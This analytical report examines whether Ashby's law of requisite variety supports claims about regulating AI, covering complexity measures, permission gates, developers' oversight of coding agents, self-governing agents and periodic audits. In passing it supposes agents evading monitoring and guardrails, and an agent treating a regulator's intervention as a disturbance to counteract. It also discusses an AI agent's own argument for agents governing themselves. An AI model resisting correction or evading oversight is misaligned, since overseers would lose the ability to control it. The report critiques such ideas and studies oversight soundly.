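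*Ashby’s law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) compares someone who controls a lake's water level with someone who tries to keep its species in balance. The two face different amounts of variety in the same lake because they care about different variables. A gate that controls the water level does not keep the lake healthy. Similarly, a bank can enforce a spending limit on an AI agent's account by declining any payment above it, however intricate the agent is, but this does not stop the agent from giving bad medical advice.

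Berrisford notes that there are scores of ways to measure complexity, so anyone who argues that regulation must match AI's complexity has to choose one and show that Ashby's law, which concerns variety, holds for it. Until they do, they are applying the law to complexity by analogy.

### A version with a proof

*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) proves a generalised version of Ashby's law for one class of complexity measures. A system's complexity depends on how closely we look at it. A gas described atom by atom is more complex than a human body made of the same atoms, but at larger scales the body is more complex. The paper therefore replaces a single number for complexity with a profile that gives an amount of information for each scale.

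Their simplest example has two rooms, each with a thermostat that is either on or off. Suppose each room needs heat half the time. The profile measures the information needed to describe both rooms at scale 1, and the information the rooms have in common at scale 2.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The rooms' needs are unrelated | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The rooms always need heat together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

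The same figures apply to the thermostats. Two thermostats that switch on and off independently of each other have 2 bits at scale 1 and none at scale 2. They cannot serve rooms that always need heat together, because those rooms require 1 bit at scale 2. A single switch for both thermostats has 1 bit at each scale, so it can serve those rooms but not rooms with unrelated needs, which require 2 bits at scale 1. (Thermostats that each respond to their own room would switch together whenever the rooms cooled together, and so would match the rooms in either case.)

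Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that a system that matches its environment must have at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale. They also prove a sum rule, which says that if the behaviour of each part stays the same, the total complexity across all scales is fixed, as it is in both rows of the table. A system can then gain complexity at one scale only by losing it at another, so "regulation should be more complex" is ambiguous unless it specifies the scale. A country that sets its whole education policy nationally will fail towns with different needs, but cities that each set their own policy towards a national corporation will fail for lack of coordination.

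Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's proof does not show that regulation must be as complex as AI, because under their definition of the environment, two states count as one if the same response works for both. This in effect makes k equal to 1. If a regulator could handle every use of a chatbot with two responses, its environment would have only two states, however complex the chatbot. The abstract of the published version, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), includes the same condition.

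The result also depends on the choice of profile. An earlier formal definition of the profile does not always obey the law, because adding parts to a system can reduce its measured complexity at larger scales. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that many analyses had already relied on such a law without a definition that satisfied it. Like Ashby's law, theirs gives only a necessary condition.

*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) observes that a large structure need not respond to small impacts, such as raindrops hitting a surface, and criticises Ashby's law for not distinguishing small impacts from large ones. This is a fair criticism of the law's familiar form, but the general form allows for small impacts through k, as it does for blows to the tortoise's shell.

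### Responses, rules and agencies

Even with an agreed measure, "more complex regulation" could mean more distinct responses available to regulators, longer rulebooks, or more agencies. Ashby's bound depends on the number of distinct responses, but Cybernetic governance measures regulatory variety by the number of rules or mechanisms, which can give a very different answer.

The law of negligence shows that a short rule can produce many different responses. Its core rule is that anyone who fails to take reasonable care, and so harms someone to whom they owed that care, must pay for the harm. A court applying this rule to AI companies may decide that a medical chatbot needed clinical testing, that a coding assistant needed a warning, and that a free poem generator needed neither. The court also adjusts the damages to the loss. If losses range from zero to $1,000,000 and the court rounds to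 the nearest $1,000, there are 1,001 possible awards, or about 10 bits of variety.

A code might contain 400 detailed rules on training data, record-keeping and labels, with a single fine of $10,000 for breaking any number of them. The agency that enforces the code can either fine a company or not, which is 1 bit of variety. Adding another 400 rules with the same penalty would double the code's length but give the agency no new response.

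This comparison slightly favors negligence law over the code. Rules influence companies before anyone breaks them, and 400 rules may lead to 400 different precautions. If we count the companies' own compliance staff as part of the regulator, the code may have plenty of variety. Counting possible awards also leaves out the drawbacks of negligence law. Without detailed information about each case, the court's choice among 1,001 possible awards will be no better than random. And a company may not find out what counted as reasonable care until after the harm.

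Extra agencies can increase the number of possible responses if they bring new powers, for example if one can recall a product and another can block a merger. But if five agencies must all agree before any of them can issue a standard stop order, they have the same two responses as a single agency with that power, to stop a product or leave it alone, and they will probably take longer to decide. If each agency acts alone, they may have many combinations of responses but no coordinated one, like cities that deal separately with a national corporation.

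Sometimes a regulator needs a different distinction more than additional rules. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, such as hiring or law enforcement. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no single purpose, so a longer list of purposes would not have helped classify it. The final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and further duties for the most capable ones, identified partly by the amount of computation used to train them. The Act did get longer, but it could cover these models because legislators found another way to classify them.

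### Varied problems and rules that change

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese makes a more modest claim in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Coglianese argues that variety is the feature of machine learning that matters most for regulation. Hospitals use it to detect cancer, credit card companies to catch fraud and airlines to run autopilots. A single company may use the same image classifier to flag harmful posts and to recommend enjoyable ones. Coglianese calls it "surely axiomatic" that when regulatory problems vary, regulation must vary too.

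This sounds like Ashby's law, but Coglianese does not cite Ashby and describes an alternative to varied regulation. At a minimum, regulators can give companies incentives to find and fix their own problems. Coglianese recommends management-based regulation, which works this way. The regulator requires each company to make a plan, watch for risks, train its staff and keep records, and sometimes to hire an outside auditor. Governments already use it for food safety and the security of chemical plants. The requirement is the same for everyone, but it leads to different precautions in a hospital and a bank.

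In Ashby's terms, the companies become part of the regulator and supply most of its variety. This description is helpful, but the case for the method doesn't need the theorem. Coglianese supports the method because regulators know too little to tell companies how to design their algorithms, and because nobody has a precise enough test for outcomes such as fairness. Research in other industries shows that management-based rules can reduce risk. The evidence on their long-term effects is less clear, and Coglianese warns that the plans may turn into routine paperwork. Counting procedures would not reveal this, because a company that has stopped paying attention can have as many written procedures as before.

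Writers who apply complexity theory to AI often recommend less detailed rules. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI systems have feedback loops and failures that spread from one system to another, so nobody can foresee all the ways they might go wrong. Rules that try to cover every contingency will therefore fall short. Open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion may work better, provided regulators keep their information up to date.

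Kolt and colleagues look at how four frameworks allow for change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary AI risk framework a "living document" and reviews it regularly, while the EU's AI Act has procedures for amending some of its provisions. The frameworks don't specify what information should lead to a change, and Kolt and colleagues think this flexibility may be an advantage. None of their 180 references is to Ashby. Their advice rests on uncertainty about how AI will develop, which would be a problem even for a regulator with an unlimited range of responses.

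More detailed rules can also create new problems. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) describes a hypothetical regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Companies respond by splitting each system into parts, including a filter, a recommender and a human reviewer, so that every part falls below the legal threshold. Each part looks acceptable by itself, but together they still discriminate. Smaller companies that can't afford this restructuring leave the market. Paz says that such things happen repeatedly but documents no cases, although companies would have an obvious incentive to behave this way.

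In Ashby's basic game, D's list of moves is fixed before play begins, whereas in Paz's example regulation leads companies to invent new moves. Paz recommends testing rules in simulations, treating them as provisional and revising them when companies adapt. Paz does not cite Ashby either, and the advice would be just as good for a simple technology whose makers were skilled at avoiding rules.

Berrisford objects that applying Ashby's law to institutions and nations is "more art than science". The law works best when one controller is tightly connected to one target and has exclusive control of the variables it is meant to regulate. In society, several controllers often act on the same target, sometimes with opposite aims, as parents and teachers may do with a child. The people being controlled also have their own goals, and somebody has to choose which of countless variables to regulate.

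Berrisford also rejects the idea, which some advocates of cybernetic governance infer from the law, that a controller should maximise its variety. For example, a government might classify citizens as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist, but act only when someone is a rich communist. It would then record four categories when it needs only two, "rich communist" and "everyone else". The extra information costs money to collect and is often of poor quality because nobody uses it. Elsewhere, Berrisford concludes that an environment of infinite variety would require infinitely many responses. This doesn't follow, because a thermostat, Berrisford's own example, ignores countless variables and has only two actions.

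The objection applies to most of the arguments for matching complexity, since the people making them haven't identified the disturbances or counted the responses. It would not apply to an agency that had done both. Suppose a medical regulator finds six kinds of failure in diagnostic AI and has evidence that each needs its own remedy. If the regulator has the legal power to order only four of those remedies, two kinds of failure will go uncorrected until it gets the power to order the other two, even if it publishes more guidance.

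## The claim that only AI can regulate AI

A regulator with too few responses could use AI to get more. Some people who build or study AI systems go further and claim that only AI can regulate AI. One argument, which doesn't use Ashby's law, is that AI systems act too fast and too often for people to review everything they do, so other AI systems must do the reviewing. Another, based on the law, is that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, should govern themselves. The two arguments need to be assessed separately, because one AI system can check another without either setting its own rules.

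### Speed and volume

The engineer Rahul Chandel argues from experience in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a 2025 Communications of the ACM blog post. Chandel's team ran a platform that sent two million confirmations, regulatory notifications and compliance alerts a second across 47 markets. Every new algorithm led to weeks of legal and compliance review, and European requirements once halted the whole operation for several weeks. Chandel proposes "autonomic governance", software that enforces the rules from inside the system and corrects violations before the harm spreads.

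Emre Kazim argues more broadly in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that "there is no effective governance without AI". Kazim writes that AI systems now make millions of decisions a second in fraud detection, trading, logistics and other fields, and that human review can at best explain a failure after the damage is done. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI, and so has a financial interest in this claim.

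The legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, are more cautious. They examine British and EU rules on online platforms and data protection, British financial regulation, and the EU's AI Act. Under these regimes, regulators mostly review what a firm has already done, using information the firm provides. Reed and colleagues think reviewers will need to see logs and test results while an AI system is running, which is "only really possible through automation". They conclude that "supervisory AI systems" will almost certainly do this work. However, automation does not have to involve AI, and this difference matters to the claim that only AI can regulate AI.

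People cannot check every decision at the volumes Kazim describes. One million decisions a second is 86.4 billion a day. A reviewer who spends 2.4 minutes on each decision can check 200 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take 432 million reviewers, and most of their answers would come too late. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day would need 500 reviewers, which is expensive but possible.

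The numbers in Chandel's own example make it look stronger than it is, because the lawyers reviewed algorithms rather than individual messages. The platform sent two million messages a second, or 172.8 billion a day, but one approval covered every message that an algorithm went on to send, so doubling the traffic would have required no extra reviews. The delays were real, but they depended on the number of new algorithms, the number of markets and the time each review took.

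### From "too few people" to "only AI"

To get from these facts to the conclusion that only AI will do, an argument needs roughly the following premises:

1. An AI system takes more actions than people can review one at a time.
2. Each action needs its own decision while the system is running.
3. Nobody can slow the system down or narrow what it does at a tolerable cost.
4. Where people cannot make the decisions, only AI can.
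5. AI can make them well enough.

Ashby's law supports a conclusion about cases where an agent takes many actions and each needs a separate decision. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, each equally likely to be harmful or harmless, with no pattern to show which. The right response is to block the harmful ones and allow the rest. A reviewer checks the first 200 and lets everything else through. The actions have 100,000 bits of variety, and the reviewer's responses have 200. The outcome is the list of which actions got the right response. For any given set of responses, that list changes if different actions are harmful, so k = 1 and at least 99,800 bits of variety remain in the outcomes.

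This step follows from the law, and it applies to any reviewer, human or AI, that handles 200 actions a day. An AI model that needs seven minutes of computing for each action could also check only about 200 a day. Advocates of AI oversight can fairly claim that AI reviewers are often much faster than people, but this is a fact about present technology and does not follow from the law.

The premise about slowing the system down is often false. A firm that uses an agent to draft contracts can cap it at 200 drafts a day, or make it wait an hour before sending anything. But a trading firm that did the same would lose most of the benefit of its software. Kazim and Chandel both take the speed of AI as given, although the companies that run these systems usually choose it.

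The weakest premise is that only AI can make the decisions people cannot. Kazim's examples of failures too fast for human review include flash crashes, in which share prices collapse within minutes. American stock exchanges already halt trading automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. (The 15-minute halts apply only before 3.25 p.m.) The system only has to compare two numbers, which doesn't require AI. It cannot prevent the first 7% of the fall, but it acts without anyone having to review individual trades.

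Some of Chandel's examples also seem to need no AI. In one, a cryptographic check blocks an algorithm from a market until it meets that market's rules. In another, "immutable code" governs when the software suspends trading in a pair of cryptocurrencies. Chandel compares the whole approach to Kubernetes, a program that restarts failed services. These examples support automating enforcement, which an engineer could do without an AI supervisor.

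### A permission table

A fixed table can also answer thousands of types of action. Imagine a company whose office agent can act only through a gateway, an ordinary program that looks up each attempted action in a table. The company distinguishes 20 operations (read, send, delete, pay and so on), 50 computer systems and five classes of data, which makes 20 × 50 × 5 = 5,000 types of action. The table gives one of three responses to each type. Four of its entries might be:

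| Operation | System | Data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Product catalogue | Public | Allow |
| Send | Outside email | Customer records | Block |
| Delete | Live database | Customer records | Block |
| Pay | Supplier accounts | Invoices | Ask a person |

On a typical day the agent attempts 100,000 actions. The gateway allows 97,000, blocks 2,850 and refers 150 to a reviewer, who can handle 200. Neither the gateway nor the table uses AI.

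People supplied the variety in the table in advance. One employee who settles 200 entries a day can fill in all 5,000 in 25 working days. Over the next 250 working days, the gateway applies those decisions to 25 million actions. Ashby treated the design of a machine as a message from the designer to the machine, and held that the law of requisite variety also applies to design. In one of his exercises, a designer has to fix three electrical resistances, each with seven possible values, which means choosing among 343 combinations, or 8.4 bits. Filling in the permission table takes up to 7,925 bits, at 1.58 bits an entry. People can send this message slowly because the gateway then applies it quickly to each action.

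The table works if an action's type determines whether the action is acceptable. One entry then covers every action of that type, so the second premise, that each action needs its own decision, is false.

Reed and colleagues similarly argue that a firm cannot rely on reviewing an agent's decisions and must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. They distinguish goal autonomy (the power to set the aim, which only the user has) from solution autonomy (the agent's freedom to choose the means). A permission table reduces solution autonomy, and the people who write it do not have to predict which of the remaining means the agent will choose.

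Tables do worse when harm depends on content. If the agent sends 5,000 emails a day to people outside the company, the table cannot distinguish a polite reply from a libel. It can only allow, block or refer them all, and referring them would raise the reviewers' load to 5,150 actions a day and require 26 reviewers. The company could restrict the agent to approved templates. The case for AI oversight is strongest when the emails have to vary widely, because an AI classifier that reads each one may then be the only affordable option.

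Combinations of actions are another weak point. The agent might copy a customer's address into a document that the company classes as public, then email the document. The table could allow both actions even though the result is a leak. If it allows 4,000 types of action, there are 16 million ordered pairs, too many to review by hand. Ordinary software can attach a "customer record" label to copied text and block the email, but it will probably miss the leak if the agent paraphrases the text. Reed and colleagues also warn that training may lead agents to find ways around monitoring and guardrails.

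An AI supervisor might notice the paraphrase, but only if it is good at recognising such things. Tests of AI judges can measure that ability, but counting the supervisor's possible responses cannot. A supervisor built on the same model as the agent could also miss the mistakes that the agent misses. Similarly, Reed and colleagues expect financial agents that come from similar models and overlapping data to converge on similar strategies without colluding.

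Whether a particular job needs AI oversight therefore depends on how well simple rules separate harmful actions from harmless ones, what reviewers cost and how accurate the available AI is. Evidence on these points could support the claim that only AI can oversee that job, but it would come from studying the job rather than from Ashby's law.

### How developers supervise software agents

The speed argument also contrasts AI with a person who checks every action, and in practice few people work that way. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents that write software. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at the same company as the three researchers,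 who are at Microsoft. The researchers had hoped for a wider mix, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

The developers supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. They discussed review the most, and it was laborious. Agents produce a lot of code, people find code they did not write hard to understand, and each correction can change several files, so the developer has to read everything again.

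To save time, the developers took shortcuts. Many judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming it had followed the plan. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, lists of functions and explanations. When they did not know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had been unfamiliar with a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if their answers agreed. How closely developers checked the work depended on the stakes. One working on a larger system approved every line, while another making a prototype was content to let the agent "run wild".

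Some of these practices reduce the variety a supervisor has to handle. One developer keeps a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. If the software enforces the list, the agent cannot cause those disturbances. Several developers split a large task into small pieces that each affect only a few files, which leaves fewer places for something to go wrong.

Tests are harder to classify. If passing a test guarantees that a program is acceptable, then a thousand different programs that pass can all safely receive the same response, "approve". One developer said that with guaranteed tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and the tests catch 40 of the faulty ones. The remaining 960 changes all look alike to the developer, who approves them, and ten faulty changes reach users. The developer is in the same position as Ashby's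 distant observer, who cannot tell a semaphore signal from its mirror image even though the two signals differ.

The probability version of the law makes this exact. Let S be what the developer looks at, such as a test report, a plan or a summary. If the developer knows about the agent's work only through S, the response R cannot carry more information about the disturbance than S does. So I(D;R) ≤ I(D;S), and for k = 1,

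H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;S).

If a summary omits a difference between two changes, a developer who relies on it cannot respond to that difference, however carefully they read. Plans have the same problem whenever an agent departs from them. One participant estimated that an agent was confidently wrong about why it had done something in 10% of cases. Skimming causes the problem more often, because the reader also misses some of what the summary contains. Trusting an agent on an unfamiliar subject gives the developer no information about the code, so it hides variety without reducing it.

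Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many faults each shortcut let through. The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to do without live monitoring. Developers would presumably rely more on the shortcuts in longer tasks. The researchers call the shortcuts "necessary adaptations", which is fair to busy developers, but they can still conceal faults. The same bound would apply to an AI reviewer that reads only the plan and the test results.

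### Agents that govern themselves

The argument that cites Ashby comes from *Why the safest AI agents might be the ones that govern themselves*, an episode of the podcast *Viable Signals*. An AI agent called the Viable System Generator made the episode. The agent runs on a schedule as an experiment in applied cybernetics, started by Norman Hilbert, an organisational consultant in Bonn with a doctorate in mathematics. Its design follows the Viable System Model of the management theorist Stafford Beer (1972), which divides an organisation into five systems that handle operations, coordination, internal control, adaptation to the environment, and identity. The notes to a later *Viable Signals* interview with Hilbert describe the three episodes before it as "synthesized monologues", and this seems to have been one of them. The agent is arguing for self-governing agents like itself, which is a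 reason for suspicion but does not make the argument wrong.

According to the show notes, every major governance framework of 2026 treats agents as objects for outsiders to govern, and by Ashby's law such governance hits a "complexity ceiling". Six projects reportedly converged on Beer's architecture independently. The proposal is to "govern the governance", meaning that outsiders should supervise an agent's internal controls rather than replace them.

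A good argument close to this one is that an agent's internal controls can leave an external regulator with less to handle. If an agent is liable to 1,000 kinds of error and catches 950 of them before they have any outside effect, the regulator has to deal with only 50. Internal controls can also use information that outsiders lack, and can act sooner. Ashby's law fits this division of labour well, since the agent's controls count as part of the regulator, as companies do under management-based regulation.

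The case for a "complexity ceiling" is weaker, because the ceiling exists only if outsiders have to respond to each of the agent's behaviours separately. A permission table or an off switch covers many behaviours with one response, so the ceiling may be far above anything the agent does. If the six projects did converge, that suggests engineers find Beer's model useful, but evidence that the resulting agents are safer would have to come from comparing the harm done by agents with and without it.

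The word "safest" is also a problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as safe. In Ashby's scheme, the set of acceptable states comes from outside the regulator. In his example of a mouse trying to escape from a cat, observers decide which of the mouse's possible states count as "living mouse". The theorem then limits how well the mouse can stay within that set. It would apply equally to any other set, so it doesn't support letting the system that people want to govern choose its own goals.

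Better self-regulation can make a badly chosen goal harder to correct. A thermostat set to 25°C turns up the heating when somebody opens a window, even if they opened it because the room was too hot. An agent that pursued goals of its own might similarly treat a regulator's intervention as a disturbance to counteract, and a larger range of responses would help it succeed. Experiments are needed to determine whether any particular agent would do this, but the possibility means that good self-regulation is not enough to show that an agent is safe.

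In the experiment, the agent writes its own governing instructions, but a human corrects them and a separate program checks their integrity. Hilbert says in the interview that agents lose motivation when they operate on their own, because such an agent "has no real reason to do something". A later episode applies the work of five philosophers to AI and concludes that an AI's assessment of itself needs external, independent evaluation. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first episode's title, but not with its proposal to govern the governance.

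Chandel's post in Communications of the ACM drew a similar objection from a reader, who commented that governance requires a separation of powers and compared Chandel's idea to letting corporations write and enforce their own laws in real time. The reader added that restarting a crashed program is nothing like refusing someone medical coverage, and that logs do not guarantee accountability if decisions come too fast for anyone to audit. Chandel replied that people would define the rules and AI would only execute them. The proposal covered routine compliance work such as fraud detection, and in a complex case the system's main job would be to stop and call a human expert.

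The objection is about conflicts of interest and accountability, not Ashby's theorem, which allows a system to regulate itself, as a body does when it keeps its temperature steady. Those are better reasons for outside control than any the theorem provides. According to SiliconANGLE, Kazim also accepts that no AI system should monitor itself and that people should set the rules and thresholds. *Open Watchbot Transparency*, a working draft that favours AI auditors, likewise proposes that they be independent of the companies they inspect and open to public scrutiny.

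Chandel's reply answers most of the objection by giving up most of the claim in the title. A difficulty remains because the original post also describes systems that interpret changing policies without human mediation and fraud checks with "adaptive thresholds". A fraud threshold determines how many honest payments a bank will block to stop one more fraudulent one. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. A lenient threshold blocks 800 fraudulent payments and 2,000 honest ones, while a strict threshold blocks 950 fraudulent payments and 20,000 honest ones. The strict threshold therefore blocks 120 more honest payments for each extra fraud it catches. If the software switches from the lenient threshold to the strict one by itself, it has changed which outcomes count as acceptable, even though people wrote the rule "stop suspicious payments". To define the rules in Chandel's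 sense, people must also choose the threshold, or at least the range within which the software may adjust it.

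## The claim that periodic audits lack the variety to oversee AI agents

A company that cannot check every action its AI agents take might hire an auditor to examine them once a year. Critics of this arrangement appeal to Ashby's law, arguing that an auditor who responds once a year cannot match agents that behave in new ways every day. Two papers from July and August 2026 make this claim, the second more confidently.

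### Janssen's criterion

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, asks when a record of what agents did can serve as evidence for a legal finding. These findings are yes-or-no facts about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company's systems or whether a human could have intervened in time. Janssen argues that a record can settle such a question only if it labels events by legal category, for example as involving "protected data", and includes the relation between events that the finding depends on, such as whether one piece of information came from another.

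Janssen's main example involves two agents at one firm. Agent A may read a "deal room" that holds confidential information about a company, and Agent B may send messages to the firm's trading desk. The firm needs an information barrier between them because its traders must not receive anything from the deal room.

Suppose the log shows that A read a file in the deal room and wrote a note, and that B read the note and sent the desk a message. It also gives the time of each action and shows that the firm permitted each one. The note might have contained the price of a planned takeover, which B passed on, or only the time of a meeting. The barrier failed in the first case and held in the second, but the log is the same in both, so no method of reading it can distinguish them. A better record would label the deal room and the desk as the two sides of the barrier and trace where the contents of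 B's message came from.

This argument does not need Ashby's law, since it does not depend on counting anyone's responses or comparing them with disturbances. It also gives no reason to prefer continuous monitoring to audits. An annual auditor with the better record can determine whether the barrier held, though perhaps months too late, which is impossible from the bare log even if it is checked every second.

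Janssen says the criterion is a necessary condition, but a record can meet it and still be false or incomplete. Tracing also fails if an agent's summary destroys the link to its source, or if a person reads one screen and types into another. Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving the same cases to three panels of experts. The first will get bare logs, the second will get logs that trace where information came from, and the third will get the traced logs with legal labels. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation, the criterion is false or trivial. Janssen has not yet reported results.

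Janssen later cites Ashby's law as one of three established results that offer "convergent support", and applies it "qualitatively" to oversight that consists only of an audit at a single point in time. Janssen argues that such an audit is "in the wrong class" for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths, because it acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen adds that this "is an application, not an information-theoretic proof." In an appendix that grades each step of the paper, this step gets a C, the grade for an inference that is defensible but contestable. Janssen also classes it as supporting, which means that the thesis does not depend on it.

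Janssen's step rests on what this report calls analogy, and Janssen comes close to calling it that. The analogy is reasonable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses "temporal variety" to mean a system's capacity to respond as often as its environment requires, and an annual audit has very little of it.

### The claim in the CASE framework

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a way for companies to govern AI agents at four scales. The framework, named after the four disciplines it draws on, uses control theory for single agents, the theory of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics for teams of people and agents, and engineering operations for whole fleets.

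A survey of cybernetics describes recent work that "argues from requisite variety" against relying on one-off audits alone. According to the survey, such an audit is in the "wrong variety class" for a fleet whose agents choose their own paths. The survey cites item 18 in its reference list, which gives the title of Janssen's paper but not the author's name. The wording is nearly the same as Janssen's, except that the survey has "wrong variety class" where Janssen has "wrong class".

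They kept one important qualification, that the audit is the only oversight, but dropped the statement that this is not a proof and any sign that Janssen's criterion rests on other grounds. A reader would reasonably suppose that Janssen set out to derive a result about audits from Ashby's law. The next sentence adds that practitioners concede "the same point" when they say that human review collapses at the speed of agents. But how fast people can review is a separate problem from how often audits happen, since an annual audit can be too rare even if a machine carries it out.

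Telukunta and colleagues are somewhat more cautious two pages later, where they describe earlier applications of Ashby to AI governance, including Janssen's, as "qualitative". They use this description to introduce their own contribution, which turns the law into a test that companies can pass or fail. They also cite Janssen for a gap that they say the literature "explicitly documents", in which overseers who lack variety appear to have too much information. The closest claim in Janssen's paper is a prediction, which Janssen has yet to test, that longer logs without labels and relations will add less and less to oversight.

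### What CASE builds on the law

Telukunta and colleagues first express the law as an inequality between the entropy of the oversight system and that of the agents' behaviour:

H(oversight) ≥ H(behaviour) − H(behaviour | oversight).

The paper concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially" because agents' variety grows while human variety is fixed. The inequality cannot support this conclusion because it holds for every oversight system. Its right-hand side is the mutual information between oversight and behaviour, which can never exceed the information in either one. Even a system that never does anything satisfies the inequality, since both sides are then zero. Ashby's bound, by contrast, includes the uncertainty that remains in the outcomes, which regulation is supposed to reduce.

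Their second formula is the test itself. The variety of the human supervisors, multiplied by a gain G, must be at least the variety of the agents at its peak:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

G stands for the tools that help supervisors, such as automatic triage, summaries and AI assistants. If a supervisor has ten responses and the agents have a million possible behaviours, G must be at least 100,000. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to block deployment whenever the inequality fails, and they suggest that regulators ask for the calculation as evidence of the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

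The formula can be corrected by defining G as the repeat number k multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes, which makes the test the general form of Ashby's law. But much of G would then depend on the task, not on tools. A supervisor whose ten responses include "suspend the agent" may already have a k of a million before anyone builds a triage system. A supervisor could also satisfy the corrected condition and still suspend the wrong agents, so satisfying it does not show, as Telukunta and colleagues think it does, that oversight is "genuine rather than ceremonial". They acknowledge that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in production, which is a serious problem if that number is supposed to determine whether a company may deploy.

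Telukunta and colleagues also derive a "zero-touch deployment paradox", in which the easier it becomes to release new agents, the faster the agents' variety outgrows the supervisors'. If each agent can behave in four ways, ten agents have about a million combinations of behaviour and twenty have about a trillion. But a supervisor who can treat each agent separately needs the same four-line table of responses in both cases. The paradox is more convincing when agents affect one another. In a scenario the paper assembles from several kinds of failure, one agent mistakes a harmless login for one made with a stolen password and records this in a shared store. Other agents then lock accounts, and thousands of plausible tickets reach the human reviewers at once. This is a good reason to control what agents write to shared stores, but it doesn't depend on the number of combinations.

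The paper's evidence does not test the claim about variety. Telukunta and colleagues coded 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that 69% involved human oversight, though it was the primary layer in only two. Their definition covers overseers who lacked the capacity, understanding or authority to act, so the 69% figure cannot show how often overseers had too few responses available. The figure also depends heavily on the secondary causes assigned to each failure. When a second AI model coded the same failures, its lists of secondary causes overlapped with the first model's by an average of only 0.17, where 1 is full agreement.

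### Two bits a year

The claim about audits can be made exact for simple cases. Suppose an auditor visits once a year and gives one of four verdicts, each requiring a different repair. A choice among four verdicts carries at most 2 bits. Ashby's law also limits a regulator to its capacity as a channel of communication, so the audit can remove at most 2 bits of uncertainty a year when k = 1. By comparison, a gate that allows or blocks each of 10,000 actions a day carries up to 10,000 bits a day, or 3.65 million a year.

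Whether 2 bits are enough depends on how failures arise.

| How failures arise | Uncertainty in a year (bits) | Least that remains after the audit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One of four equally likely faults, which lasts until someone repairs it | 2 | 0 |
| Each action has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others | about 295,000 | about 295,000 |
| Each action is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, independently of the others | 3,650,000 | 3,649,998 |

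In the first row, the fault might be a setting that gives the agents access to the wrong files. Failures there are few and persistent, so Ashby's law allows for an audit that deals with them. In the other rows, new failures arise with each action, and the audit cannot work as the sole regulator. A more detailed audit would make little difference, because even if the auditor passed or failed each of 200 controls, the report would carry at most 200 bits. The gate has enough capacity in every row, provided it can recognise which actions are harmful.

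Even a persistent fault can do a lot of damage before the auditor arrives. If it makes 1% of actions harmful and is equally likely to start on any day of the year, the average wait for the next audit is about six months, during which the agent takes some 18,000 harmful actions. That delay may be acceptable if the firm can reverse them. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for real-time measures, such as asking a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. This argument depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, so it would apply even to an agent that could do only one thing.

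Some failures are easier to find in an audit than in a check before each action. A lending agent may turn down applicants from one neighbourhood more often than equally reliable applicants from another, a pattern visible only across many applications. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes enforcing a rule at runtime only if the system can observe the relevant facts and determine whether an action breaks the rule before the action takes effect. It proposes leaving the rule to a later audit if the system cannot do this but the evidence survives.

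Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a similar distinction between persistent and fresh failures when they recommend how often to audit the most advanced AI companies. They suggest annual or twice-yearly assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They want continuous automated monitoring for the things that change fastest, such as a model's configuration and how people use it, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

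CASE includes its own periodic audit. Telukunta and colleagues recommend that companies assess themselves every quarter and rate their maturity on a five-level scale. Each rating carries 2.3 bits, or 9.3 bits a year. The recommendation is consistent with their criticism of audits, since they object only to audits as the sole mechanism of oversight. The assessment is also a sensible use of so few bits, because it checks whether controls exist and work.

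### How audits change what firms do

Audits are rarely the sole regulator, because an audited firm usually has controls of its own. The firm's permission tables, gates and staff supply the daily responses, and the prospect of an audit gives the firm a reason to keep those controls working. According to the London School of Economics, its accounting professor Michael Power traced the spread of auditing to a shift from direct government towards regulation that relies on organisations to control themselves.

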